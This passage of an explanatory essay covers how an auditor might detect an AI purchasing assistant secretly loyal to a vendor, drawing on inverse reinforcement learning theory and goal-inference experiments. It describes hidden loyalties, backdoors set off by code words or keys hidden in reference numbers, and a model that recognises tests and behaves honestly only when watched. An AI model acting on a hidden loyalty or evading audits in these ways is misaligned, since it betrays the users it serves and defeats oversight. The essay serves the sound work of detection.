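Even complete knowledge of a softmax agent's choices does not reveal the timing of its rewards, as in the case of the referral firm, or how a reward is spread over the possible results of an action. Suppose a marketplace assigns each order to V or W by tossing a coin. The assistant's willingness to use the marketplace depends on the average of its reward when V gets the order and its reward when W does. An assistant that cares only about V will therefore use the marketplace as often as one that cares equally strongly about W alone.

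If the observer has only a record of what the agent did, rather than a full description of what it would do, the observer also cannot infer the agent's rewards in situations that cannot arise. For example, if a purchasing assistant would betray the office in a merger negotiation but is never allowed to negotiate one, its record will not reveal this.

Skalse and colleagues found that, of the types of data they studied, noisy comparisons between arbitrary stretches of behaviour leave the least ambiguity about an agent's rewards. They leave undetermined only the rewards of impossible events. An auditor might try to collect such comparisons by asking the assistant which of two outcomes it prefers. But their theorem assumes that the answers reflect the agent's real rewards, and a model with a secret loyalty may answer falsely.

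Skalse and colleagues also ask when ambiguity matters. It is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. An auditor who wants to name a beneficiary can therefore tolerate a good deal of ambiguity, such as not knowing whether the assistant values V's profit at 0.8 or 1.2, as long as V is the only beneficiary in every explanation that fits. Ambiguity is a problem for the auditor only when two explanations that fit equally well have different beneficiaries.

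Predicting what the assistant will do elsewhere is harder. If the marketplace stopped tossing coins and sent every order to V, the earlier record would be equally consistent with the assistant using the marketplace constantly or hardly at all. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the new environment works differently from the old one, the reward function learned in the old one can be essentially unconstrained. Their result assumes that rewards depend on what happens after an action, as a beneficiary's gains usually do.

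### Parties whose interests coincide

Welfare weights turn the search for a beneficiary into a set of equations. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of the odds between two offers is proportional to the difference in their value. If the user's weight is 1 and the offers take equal effort, then

(1/β) log [P(a) / P(b)] = Δuser + w_V × ΔV + w_W × ΔW

where each Δ is how much more that party gains from offer a than from offer b. The observer can measure everything in this equation except the two weights.

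Suppose W always makes half of what V makes, perhaps because it supplies V's parts. Then ΔW is always half of ΔV, and the last two terms merge into (w_V + ½w_W) × ΔV. An assistant with a weight of 1 on V and none on W makes exactly the same choices as one with a weight of 2 on W and none on V. Observing a million orders would give a very precise estimate of w_V + ½w_W, but would not show how it divides between V and W.

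One choice in which V gains and W loses is enough to distinguish loyalty to V from loyalty to W. Suppose offer A is worth 2 to the user and nothing to either vendor. Offer D is worth 1 to the user, but V gains 2 and W loses 2, perhaps because D uses another supplier's parts. At β = 1, an assistant that values V's gains as much as the user's buys D 73% of the time, compared with 5% for one that values W's gains that much. So a single purchase of D is about 15 times as probable under loyalty to V as under loyalty to W.

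Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, give the general condition for an agent whose reward is a weighted sum of known quantities. The observer can recover all the weights only if the options differ in as many independent directions as there are weights. A single fixed menu must therefore have at least one more option than there are unknown weights. When there are many suspects, the observer needs to vary the offers, because repeating the same few doesn't help.

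An auditor can often design a test in which two possible beneficiaries' interests conflict, even if they don't conflict in everyday business. A chief executive and her company usually prosper together, but the auditor can invent a decision that triggers her bonus and costs the company money. If one beneficiary owns the other outright, the auditor can tell the assistant that the owner has just sold it. These tests work only if the assistant believes the story. For some pairs, no believable story will put their interests in conflict, so the auditor has to look for other evidence, such as records of who had access to the model's training.

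### Harming a rival and helping a friend

An assistant may favour V because it is hostile to W. Suppose V and W are the only sellers, their offers are equally good for the user, and whoever wins the order gains 2 points. An assistant with a weight of 1 on V and 0 on W picks V 88% of the time. One with a weight of 0 on V and −1 on W does the same, because the choice depends only on w_V − w_W, which is 1 for both.

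The difference matters because an enemy of W may be working for someone other than V, such as an investor who has bet against W's shares. Adding a third seller, X, with an equally good offer and no connection to V or W, lets us tell the two agents apart. The friend of V now picks V 79% of the time and splits the rest evenly between W and X. The enemy of W picks V and X 47% of the time each and W only 6%. In terms of Bergerault and colleagues' condition, two options were too few because they gave only one difference from which to infer two weights.

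Bergerault and colleagues study a related problem in games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward so it can choose a good strategy later. They show that in some games, a leader who only observes responses to one fixed strategy cannot guarantee that its later choice will be close to the best, even with infinite data. An office that only reads its purchase log has a similar problem.

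Their remedy is an algorithm that keeps changing the leader's strategy to provoke informative responses. They tested it in artificial games and in a simulation of rangers and poachers. Its shortfall from the best possible strategy is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of interactions, so cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many interactions. They also prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in the hardest games. Well-chosen tests make the answer attainable, but an accurate answer may still take many tests.

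### Help as a means to something else

The assistant may favour V only as a way to benefit someone else. If V buys its paper from a certain mill and the assistant secretly serves the mill, every order the assistant sends to V will look like loyalty to V.

Amin and Singh illustrate the problem with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x and sometimes passes through square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y, but less, and visit it when it lies on the way. Both explanations predict the same paths, but moving the walls can distinguish between them. In one new maze, the agent's path shows that it does value y. In another, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which gives some indication of how much it values y.

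The office could look for orders in which V has switched to another mill. If the assistant stops favouring V in those orders, it was favouring V as a means to some other end. If it switches to favouring W just as W starts buying from the original mill, that mill is the most likely beneficiary.

Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning. They show that observing agents with the same reward function in two environments can be enough to identify that function, apart from a constant added to every reward. The environments must differ sufficiently in what the actions lead to or in how much the agents discount the future. They differ enough if no assignment of future values can explain away the behaviour in both environments at once, except for values that are the same everywhere in at least one of them.

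That condition is awkward to check, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write a system of linear equations in the unknown values from both settings and compute the rank of its matrix, which is the number of independent equations. With n situations in each setting, there are 2n unknown values, and the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 situations and five actions, the rank was always 35, the value needed to recover the reward. A similar condition covers three or more settings.

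Some settings help more than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Teaching an agent in the first world gives it a reward function that works in both, but teaching it only in the second leaves some of the reward undetermined, even with unlimited feedback. Likewise, an auditor who adds a hundred orders in which V still uses the same mill gains no evidence about the mill.

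These theorems suit AI systems better than people in one respect, because an auditor can run the same model in as many settings as they like. But the theorems require the reward to stay the same across settings, and a model's preferences may shift with context.

Rolland and colleagues also found a case that no number of settings can resolve. If part of the situation changes regardless of what the agent does, the reward attached to that part cannot be fully identified. Their examples include the wind in a grid world and economic shocks to a firm. An assistant might value a general boom in the paper trade because it enriches V, but if nothing the assistant does can affect the boom, we cannot infer this from its choices.

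Ambiguity about the reward does not always prevent useful conclusions. In the grid world, Rolland and colleagues observed agents under four wind patterns and could predict behaviour under new ones, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for full identification. They could still recover the reward exactly by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment). A short list of candidate beneficiaries with known gains should help an auditor in the same way, as long as no two candidates' gains always rise and fall together.

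Economists often use another assumption, which works even within a single setting. As Kang explains, if the analyst knows the reward for one action in every situation, the observed choices determine the rewards for all the other actions. In a study of bus maintenance, the action with the known reward was replacing the engine. For the purchasing assistant, it might be handing the task back to the office, which the auditor could assume is worth nothing to anyone. But if V benefits from the delay this causes, the assumption is false and will distort the other estimates.

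### How few tests might do

Amin and Singh show how an experimenter with complete control could measure how much an agent values each outcome. The experimenter first runs a knockout tournament in which the agent chooses between pairs of outcomes, such as "V gets the order" and "W gets the order", and each round eliminates half the candidates for the most valued outcome. A similar tournament finds the least valued. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining outcome and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds of the gamble until the agent is about to switch. Those odds give the outcome's value on a scale from worst to best.

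With 1,000 outcomes, each of the two tournaments takes ten rounds. Each later round halves the remaining interval, so seven more rounds locate every value to within about 1% of the full range. The total is 27 specially built environments, each containing up to 1,000 choices. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, which is encouraging when the list of possible principals is long but finite.

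The method assumes an agent that never makes mistakes, so an auditor of a softmax agent would have to repeat each comparison many times. It also assumes that the experimenter can make any action lead to any result, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. They therefore studied an experimenter who can only move the walls of a ten-by-ten maze. With a single maze, the best method they tried still misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on a scale of 0 to 10. With several mazes, always picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions comes close to the best possible plan.

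An auditor of an AI agent works between these extremes. Most of the agent's environment is text, which the auditor can write freely, but the scenarios must be ones the agent will take seriously.

### Loyalty that acts one time in a hundred

So far the loyalty has applied to every order. Suppose instead that the assistant favours V in a random 1% of orders and serves only the user in the rest, and that the office cannot tell which orders are which. With offers A and B from the original purchasing example, an honest assistant buys B 26.9% of the time, and one that is always loyal to V buys it 73.1% of the time. The occasionally loyal assistant buys B at a rate of

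0.99 × 26.9% + 0.01 × 73.1% = 27.4%

The difference from honesty is 0.46 percentage points. The prior odds of loyalty are again 1 to 1,000. For the odds to become even, the likelihood ratios must multiply to 1,000, so their logarithms must sum to ln 1,000 = 6.91.

If the loyalty is always active, each B adds 1 to that sum and each A subtracts 1. The average gain per order is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462, and the office needs 6.91 / 0.462, or about 15 orders.

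If the loyalty is active in an unknown 1% of orders, a purchase of B multiplies the odds by only 1.017, and a purchase of A divides them by 1.006. The two effects almost cancel. For two purchase rates this close together, the average gain per order is approximately

(difference in rates)² / (2p(1 − p)) = 0.00462² / (2 × 0.269 × 0.731) = 0.0000543

where p is the honest rate. Dividing 6.91 by 0.0000543 gives about 127,000 orders. The loyalty is 100 times rarer but takes roughly 8,500 times as many orders to detect, because the difference in rates enters the formula squared.

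Over 127,000 orders, the honest assistant would buy B about 34,200 times and the occasionally loyal one about 590 times more. This small difference is weak grounds for an accusation, because an honest assistant would buy B as often as the occasionally loyal one if its β were 0.977 instead of 1. So would an assistant that always gave V a tiny weight of 0.012, which means that with these two offers no amount of data could distinguish constant slight loyalty from rare complete loyalty. If B earned V 20 points instead of 2, enough data could distinguish them, because the slightly loyal assistant would buy B 32% of the time and the occasionally loyal one 28%.

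The office does much better if it can recognise the orders in which the loyalty is active, because it then needs only about 15 of them, which turn up in about 1,500 orders. If it can produce the activation condition at will, 15 orders are enough. Testing is still practical if it has to guess the condition. With 50 equally plausible conditions, the prior odds for each are about 1 to 50,000, and testing each one takes about 23 orders, or some 1,200 in all.

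In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) analyses a model that behaves safely except on rare triggering inputs. Any unsafe response is unmistakable, so the tester only has to hit a trigger once. This takes 100 random tests on average if one input in 100 is a trigger, and 1,000 if one in 1,000 is. In the second case, a 95% chance of hitting a trigger takes 2,996 tests. The purchasing assistant is far harder to catch because each disloyal purchase looks like an ordinary lapse. An assistant that served V through a blatant act, such as sending V the office's confidential budget, would be closer to Srivastava's case.

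Until a test hits a trigger, the unsafe model responds exactly as a safe one would. Passing a long run of random tests is still some evidence of safety, because they would probably have hit a trigger if there were any, but this evidence builds up slowly. If one input in 1,000 would be a trigger, 100 clean random tests lower the odds that the model is unsafe by only about 10%, while 2,996 cut them about twentyfold. Choosing tests cleverly doesn't help if the triggers follow no pattern the tester can exploit. Srivastava also proves, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that someone with a secret key could set off the behaviour every time, while a tester without the key would have practically no chance of doing so, however well the tests were designed. An order form could carry such a key in what looks like a random reference number.

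A loyalty that activates whenever V has a lot to gain is easier to find, because auditors would try such situations early. Someone planting a loyalty therefore has a reason to prefer an arbitrary trigger, such as a code word. But the principal then has to get the trigger into the assistant's inputs, and the assistant will miss any opportunity to benefit V when nobody has included it.

### An agent that knows it is being watched

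All these calculations assume that the assistant behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Srivastava cites research suggesting that some models can tell evaluation from real use. Suppose a disloyal assistant recognises every test and chooses exactly as an honest one would. Then

P(test results | loyal to V) = P(test results | honest)

and the likelihood ratio is 1, whatever the results. If the odds of loyalty were 1 to 1,000 before the tests, they are still 1 to 1,000 after a million of them. Offers that set V against W, third sellers and new environments are all useless here, because the assistant gives the honest response to each.

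If the assistant recognises 99 tests in 100 and behaves loyally to V in the one it misses, its loyalty again shows in only 1% of choices. The office would again need about 127,000 tests, even if every one pitted V's interests against the office's own. If the assistant recognised only 90 tests in 100, about 1,300 would be enough. Making tests harder to recognise can therefore greatly reduce the number needed. The office could build its tests from real orders, or examine past orders that the assistant had no reason to think anyone would check.

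Neither approach works if the assistant assumes that someone is always watching. A disloyal assistant could then purchase honestly for years. The office would benefit, but the clean record would not be evidence that the assistant is loyal to it, or a reason to stop watching.

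## How prior beliefs and assumptions about rationality change the answer

An office suspects that its purchasing assistant secretly serves vendor V. If the office starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 and sets the rationality parameter β to 1, it needs about fifteen orders to reach even odds that the assistant is loyal to V. The office has no measurements to support its choice of starting odds or β, and different choices can reverse the conclusion when the record holds only a few dozen orders.

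The offers are the same as in the original purchasing example, where A is worth 2 to the user, and B is worth 1 to the user and 2 to V. Each choice of B multiplies the odds of loyalty to V by exp(β), and each choice of A divides them by the same factor, so the evidence from the choices depends only on β and how many more times the agent chose B than A. The table changes one assumption at a time.

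| Prior odds of loyalty to V | β | Lead at which loyalty to V overtakes honesty | Odds of loyalty at that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000, shared among 500 vendors | 1 | 14 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 to 1 |

### The starting odds

Someone who thinks loyalty is ten times rarer than the office does needs a lead about 2.3 purchases larger to reach the same conclusion. A loyal assistant produces that extra lead in about five orders. But if the loyalty affects only 1% of orders, and the observer doesn't know which, it takes about 42,000 further orders to overcome a tenfold difference in prior odds, so in practice the conclusion will depend on the starting odds.

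With 500 vendors, the office needs more evidence to accuse any one of them, because it may suspect that its assistant serves a vendor but not know which. If it spreads odds of 1 to 1,000 evenly over all 500, the odds for V are 1 to 500,000. An office that ignored the number of vendors, tracked each one in a separate set of orders and raised the alarm at a lead of seven would accuse an average of 0.46 innocent vendors per honest assistant. A reliable tip that names V removes this problem, so auditors who know the principal's name need much less evidence.

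Laboratory models of social goals usually avoid the question of priors by giving every goal the same probability. Ullman and colleagues did this with their Large agent's four possible goals. That was reasonable in their experiment because they had written the scenarios to include plenty of helping and hindering, and the viewers picked from the same four goals.

Secret loyalties are presumably much rarer than helpers in a psychology experiment. If the office gave honesty and loyalty to V equal prior probabilities, a single purchase of B would raise the probability of loyalty to 73%, although an honest assistant buys B in 27% of orders. Equal priors do even worse with a long list of suspects, because each added vendor raises the prior probability of disloyalty. If the office gave the same probability to honesty as to loyalty to each of 500 vendors, it would be 99.8% sure of disloyalty before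 the assistant had bought anything.

Nobody knows how common secret loyalties are, so an auditor can report just the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own prior odds. For example, a lead of seven is about 1,100 times as probable from a loyal assistant as from an honest one. Readers still have to accept the auditor's β to use this ratio.

### The assumed error rate

At β = 2, an honest assistant would buy B in only 12% of orders. Each purchase of B is therefore stronger evidence of secret loyalty and multiplies the odds by 7.4, so a lead of four is enough. But if the assistant is more careless than the office thinks and its true β is 1, the office will calculate a 75% probability of secret loyalty at that lead when the correct figure is 5%. About 18 in 1,000 honest assistants with β = 1 would reach a lead of four by luck.

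Assuming too low a β delays the conclusion. If an office assumed a β of 0.5 for a loyal assistant whose true β was 1, it would wait for a lead of fourteen, which would take about thirty orders to reach instead of the fifteen needed under the correct β.

The office can estimate β from orders in which no suspected vendor has anything at stake. If the assistant picks the worse of two offers one point apart about 27% of the time, β is near 1, and if it does so about 12% of the time, β is near 2. This estimate applies to orders involving a suspected vendor only if the assistant is equally careful with them, which may not be true if V's products are harder to compare.

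A wrong β can also make an honest assistant appear slightly loyal to V. Suppose the office fixes the user's weight at 1, assumes that β is 2 and estimates only the weight on V. An honest assistant with a true β of 1 makes more mistakes than the office expects, and the office can account for them only by giving V a positive weight. The estimate is 0.25, and examining more orders doesn't correct it. If the office varied the offers and estimated the user's weight too, it would find 0.5 for the user and zero for V, which correctly clears the assistant.

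### The explanation nobody listed

So far the office has considered only honesty and loyalty. Suppose V is a famous brand and the assistant gives any famous brand 2 extra points, whoever owns it. It then values B at 3 and buys it 73% of the time, the same rate as an assistant loyal to V.

If the office doesn't consider a taste for famous brands as an explanation, it will attribute the whole record to loyalty to V. At a lead of ten and prior odds of 1 to 1,000, it calculates a 96% probability of loyalty. If it had considered that taste and judged it fifty times as common as loyalty to V, the same record would make loyalty only 2% probable. As with the mistaken concierge, more observations of the same kind would not help distinguish the two explanations.

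Leaving an explanation off the list amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Stanley and colleagues warn about one example, motives missing from a utility function. The omission does the most damage when the missing explanation is common and the listed one is rare, as here.

Once the office has thought of the brand explanation, it can test it on orders where V competes with an equally famous rival, X, whose offer is just as good for the user. An assistant that likes famous brands would split these orders evenly between V and X, while one loyal to V would buy from V 88% of the time. If the assistant is loyal, about twelve such orders would be enough to overcome the fifty-to-one odds in favor of the brand explanation.

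If the idea had never occurred to the office, it would have no reason to run that test, but it could still check whether its best explanation fits orders that have nothing to do with V. If the assistant is loyal only to V, it should treat X like any other seller. If it also pays a premium for X, something is missing from the list. Reserving some probability for "none of the above" also helps, though it is hard to say what that hypothesis predicts.

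### Incompetence or disloyalty

The assistant may be trying to serve the office and making mistakes that happen to favour V, an explanation flexible enough to fit any record. For example, it may misread V's product descriptions and overestimate every V offer by 2 points. An assistant with this error also buys B 73% of the time.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). The identifiability theorems assume that the observer knows the planner. Without that knowledge, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the agent in more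 environments doesn't necessarily help, because the ambiguity remains even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, a standard way of making Occam's razor precise. They then construct three absurd pairs that fit any behaviour:

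- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The agent wants only to do whatever it in fact does in each situation, and plans perfectly.
- The agent wants to avoid doing what it does, and always picks the action it likes least.

Each of these explanations needs only a program that reproduces the behaviour, plus a few extra lines. Any other explanation must reproduce the behaviour too, so it can't be much shorter. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot rule these explanations out.

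They also show that if a pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), an agent with the opposite goals that always chooses the worst means to them. An assistant that plans well and wants V to prosper therefore behaves exactly like one that plans as badly as possible and wants V to fail. The program for the second assistant is only a couple of minus signs longer. A strict simplicity rule might still penalise the extra length, but a different choice of programming language can change program lengths by at least as much.

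A weaker part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible description of a person, the one other people would accept, is much longer than the absurd ones. A sensible description would have to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a long description may still be the shortest one available. If an agent's behaviour comes from goals and flawed reasoning, describing those might be the most compact way to reproduce it.

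Physics seems to face a similar problem, since one could write the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and do without laws, yet physicists still find laws. The comparison is imperfect because physicists are trying to predict events, whereas dividing behaviour into wants and errors is a further step after prediction. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the result about opposite goals still holds.

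People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what agents tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. The softmax rule, with its random errors, is one such assumption. An auditor might also assume that honest mistakes don't change with a company's interests. If the assistant stops overrating a product line on the day V sells it, and starts overrating another on the day V buys it, almost everyone would call that loyalty. It could in principle be a very peculiar error, and ruling that out requires an assumption about errors, though an easy one to accept.

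With such assumptions, ordinary tests become useful again. The office could give the assistant a verified table of prices and quality scores. If the assistant had been misreading V's descriptions, its purchases of B should drop from 73% to 27%, while a loyal assistant's purchases would not change. The test assumes that the table corrects the misreading.

V gains from the extra orders whether the assistant is loyal to V, confused or perversely hostile, so the office can identify who benefits without knowing the motive. It does need to know the motive to decide what to do next, because better data will correct a confused assistant but not one that is disloyal to the office.

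The other solution is to use evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

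Someone who knew her decision procedure could tell them apart. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. Similarly, the auditor could check whether the purchasing assistant works out V's profit before it chooses. This requires knowing what the parts of the procedure represent. Armstrong and Mindermann's versions have variables whose names show this, but a neural network does not. If the loyalty was planted, training records may be easier to interpret than the network.

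### Which wrong assumptions ruin the inference

No observer has a perfect account of how an agent's goals lead to its actions, so it matters how much the errors in that account distort the conclusion. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study whether an observer would still infer the right reward function if the agent chose its actions by a different rule from the one the observer assumes. They mostly consider the case of unlimited data.

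A wrong β is harmless in that it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, which leaves the agent's ranking of possible courses of action unchanged. It is no longer harmless if the office fixes the user's weight in advance, as in the example with the spurious weight of 0.25, or if data are scarce, since β determines how quickly suspicion grows.

The softmax rule can be a less accurate description of the agent if the observer only wants to know which course of action the agent likes best. It gives the right answer for any agent that takes every option sometimes and its best option most often. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay that summarises an earlier paper, gives the example of an agent that takes its best option except for an occasional random choice. Contrary to the softmax rule, this agent makes serious mistakes as often as minor ones, but an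 observer who assumes softmax will still learn what it likes best. The inferred sizes of the welfare weights would be unreliable, because they depend on how often the agent makes each mistake.

Assuming that the agent never makes mistakes is much riskier. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, any error in this assumption can make the inference wrong.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, the error in the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. They measure this error on a scale from 0 to 1, on which functions 0.5 apart have almost nothing in common. The result holds for the softmax rule, for perfect optimality and for a very wide range of other rules.

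A credit deal shows how an error of 0.01 in the assumed discount factor can make an honest assistant look loyal to V. V offers the office 1,000 points now in return for 1,010 next month. An honest assistant with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 values the deal at 1,000 − 0.99 × 1,010 = 0.1, so at β = 1 it accepts about half the time. An auditor who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 thinks the office gains 10.2 points and V loses the same amount, and so expects an honest assistant to accept almost every time. To explain the refusals, the auditor has to conclude that the assistant gives V's losses 99% as much weight as the office's gains.

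The auditor would estimate the weight on V at about zero from ordinary orders, in which everyone gains at once. This would conflict with the other estimate, so the auditor would know that some assumption was wrong.

Mistakes about the effects of actions may be harder to avoid, since an auditor can only roughly estimate how a slanted market summary affects V's sales. A short list of suspects may not protect the auditor, as the credit example shows. The essay reports that, more generally, restricting the possible reward functions changes the results very little.

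Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The result is less alarming because their proof relies on agents that are nearly indifferent. Suppose two offers are equally good for the user and V gains 2 points from one of them. At β = 1, an assistant with a weight of 0.01 on V picks that offer 50.5% of the time, and one with a weight of −0.01 picks it 49.5% of the time. Even 1,000 orders would not reliably show whether an assistant slightly favours or slightly disfavours V, but V gains or loses very little from either one.

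These theorems show that a slightly wrong assumption can ruin the inference, but not how often it will. Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they also identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the assumed behaviour. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the paper's distance measure can count very different reward functions as close, and that the paper leaves open whether one of its main conditions usually holds. The small biases that cause large errors are also adversarial, and whoever plants a loyalty has a motive to look for them.

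Simulations suggest that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality is a serious mistake in practice too. In *Human irrationality* (2021), an observer who always assumed a softmax agent with β = 10 did much worse than one who knew which kind of irrationality the agent had. The loss was far greater than any difference between the kinds. In one example, a short-sighted agent looks no more than four steps ahead, so it heads for a nearby reward without noticing another one further away. The softmax observer concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one, or better. Similarly, an assistant that reads only the first few search results could seem loyal to whichever vendor usually appears in them.

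### The options the assistant really had

That assistant never considered the other vendors' offers, so it never rejected them. Under the softmax rule, the probability of a choice depends on all the alternatives, so the same purchase can be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on which other options the observer thinks were available.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging and not a cheaper packet with more peanuts. An observer who thinks the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

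Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds, where a robot inferred a simulated person's preferences from a route the person demonstrated. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which routes the robot thought were possible. In every category of mistake, at least half of the cases led to no loss in the robot's later performance, and some mistakes even improved it. The losses were by far the largest when the robot wrongly thought the best route was available to the person and also didn't know about some of the person's real options. The average loss there was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot knew of all the person's real options but imagined extra ones.

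The robot can then learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person chooses between two bad routes and picks the better one. If the robot knows only about that route and several good ones, the person will seem to have picked the worst route on purpose.

The same could happen to the office. Suppose its rules allow the assistant to choose only between offers F and G, which are equally good for the user. V gains 1 point from F and nothing from G. If the assistant values V's gains as much as the user's, it picks F 73% of the time at β = 1, compared with 50% for an honest assistant. Five purchases of F in a row therefore multiply the odds that the assistant is loyal to V by 6.7. But suppose the auditor doesn't know the rules and thinks the choice was between F and H, an offer that is equally good for the user and earns V 3 points. Choosing F then looks like passing up a chance to help V. The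 auditor divides the odds by about 1,300 after the same five purchases, so the disloyal assistant looks honest.

The auditor's list of options is obviously wrong if the assistant buys something that the auditor thought was unavailable. Otherwise, Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, which made the worst errors less likely in their simulations. A long list can still cause errors, as when the observer of the peanut shopper included a packet that the shopper never saw.

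AI agents are easier to study than shoppers in this respect, because the office can log every search result and web page the assistant received. The log shows what the assistant could have compared, but the model may have given some offers little attention, as the shopping agents that favoured certain grid positions did.

The log can also make a disloyal assistant look innocent. If the assistant searches only V's catalogue, every purchase from V will look like the best choice among the offers it received. The auditor should treat the search itself as a choice and compare it with the other searches the assistant could have run.

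## What people infer when they watch agents help and hinder

People constantly infer each other's goals, with no list of explanations to choose from and no measured error rate. To study how, cognitive scientists show people short scenes, ask what the characters want, and compare the answers with a model's. A close match suggests that people reason somewhat as the model does. In that case, an employee reading the purchasing assistant's orders might draw sensible conclusions about whom it serves without doing any calculations.

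The usual measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when one set of answers rises in a straight line with the other and 0 when the two have no linear relationship.

### Viewers of the maze

Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults their animations of Small and Large. The 96 clips covered 24 scenarios, each shown in full and cut short at three earlier points. After each clip, the viewers chose one of four goals for Large (reach the flower, reach the tree, help Small or hinder Small) and rated their confidence. The researchers averaged these choices, weighted by confidence, and compared the averages with the inverse-planning model and its cue-based alternative.

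Across all the clips, the two models matched viewers' judgments similarly well, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for cues. The cue model matched judgments about the flower and the tree slightly better, and both models did equally well at separating social goals from those two goals. They differed most on whether Large was helping or hindering, where the correlation was 0.73 for inverse planning and only 0.44 for cues. In many clips where viewers were confident of one or the other, the cue model gave helping and hindering about the same probability.

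Viewers' judgments matched the inverse-planning model's most closely after the full videos, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.77 for the cue-based model. Viewers and the inverse-planning model rated the same goal most likely in 23 of the 24 scenarios. In the remaining one, both rated hindering and wanting the flower almost equally likely.

The cue model transferred poorly between mazes with and without a movable boulder, with correlations of 0.42 in one direction and 0.36 in the other. But inverse planning also had an advantage, because Ullman and colleagues chose the range of its reward settings to fit these same scenarios.

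Viewers and the model sometimes disagreed partway through a video, most clearly when Large nudged Small towards a goal that Small was about to reach anyway. The viewers saw this as help, perhaps because they pictured a more devoted helper than the one in the model. With ρ = 9, the highest value that Ullman and colleagues allowed, a push that adds only 0.1 to Small's expected reward is 3.5 times as probable from a helper as from an indifferent agent, compared with 1.4 times at ρ = 2. Or people may treat a push in the right direction as friendly whether or not it achieves anything. An employee with that habit might attach a lot of weight to small favours, such as the assistant's reminder about an offer from V that the office was going to accept anyway.

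Ullman and colleagues also mention that their helper acts only if Small has some chance of getting a worthwhile reward, whereas people often help each other towards goals they think are hopeless.

### Who is hunting with whom

Large has only one agent to help in the maze, but Shum and colleagues asked 37 people in the United States to work out alliances among three hunters. The participants watched the nine hunting scenes a few moves at a time. At three points in each scene, they used a slider to judge whether each of the three possible pairs was cooperating, which gave 81 average ratings to compare with the model's.

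The model matched these ratings well, whether all three, two or none of the hunters were working together. It matched them more closely when it averaged over all possible alliances than when it used only the most likely one. This suggests that people also keep several explanations in mind while the evidence is ambiguous.

In a second experiment with the same scenes, participants predicted each hunter's next move. Across 216 data points, their predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the model's. A simpler model, in which hunters anticipate one another but never plan jointly, explained significantly less of the variation in participants' predictions.

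In one scene people concluded sooner than the model that B and C were a team. Shum and colleagues suggest that this is because people expect cooperation to be common, while the model gave every alliance the same prior. Raising the model's prior on cooperation made its answers more like people's. In other scenes people tended to be slower and less certain than the model.

It is less clear here than in the maze that people were reasoning about plans. Hunters have to close in on a stag together to catch it, so a viewer who only noticed two hunters converging might give much the same answers. The varied layouts make this shortcut less reliable, but Shum and colleagues did not test a model based on such cues. They propose future scenes with doors and blocked paths, where allies need not move towards the same place.

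### How much does this person value me?

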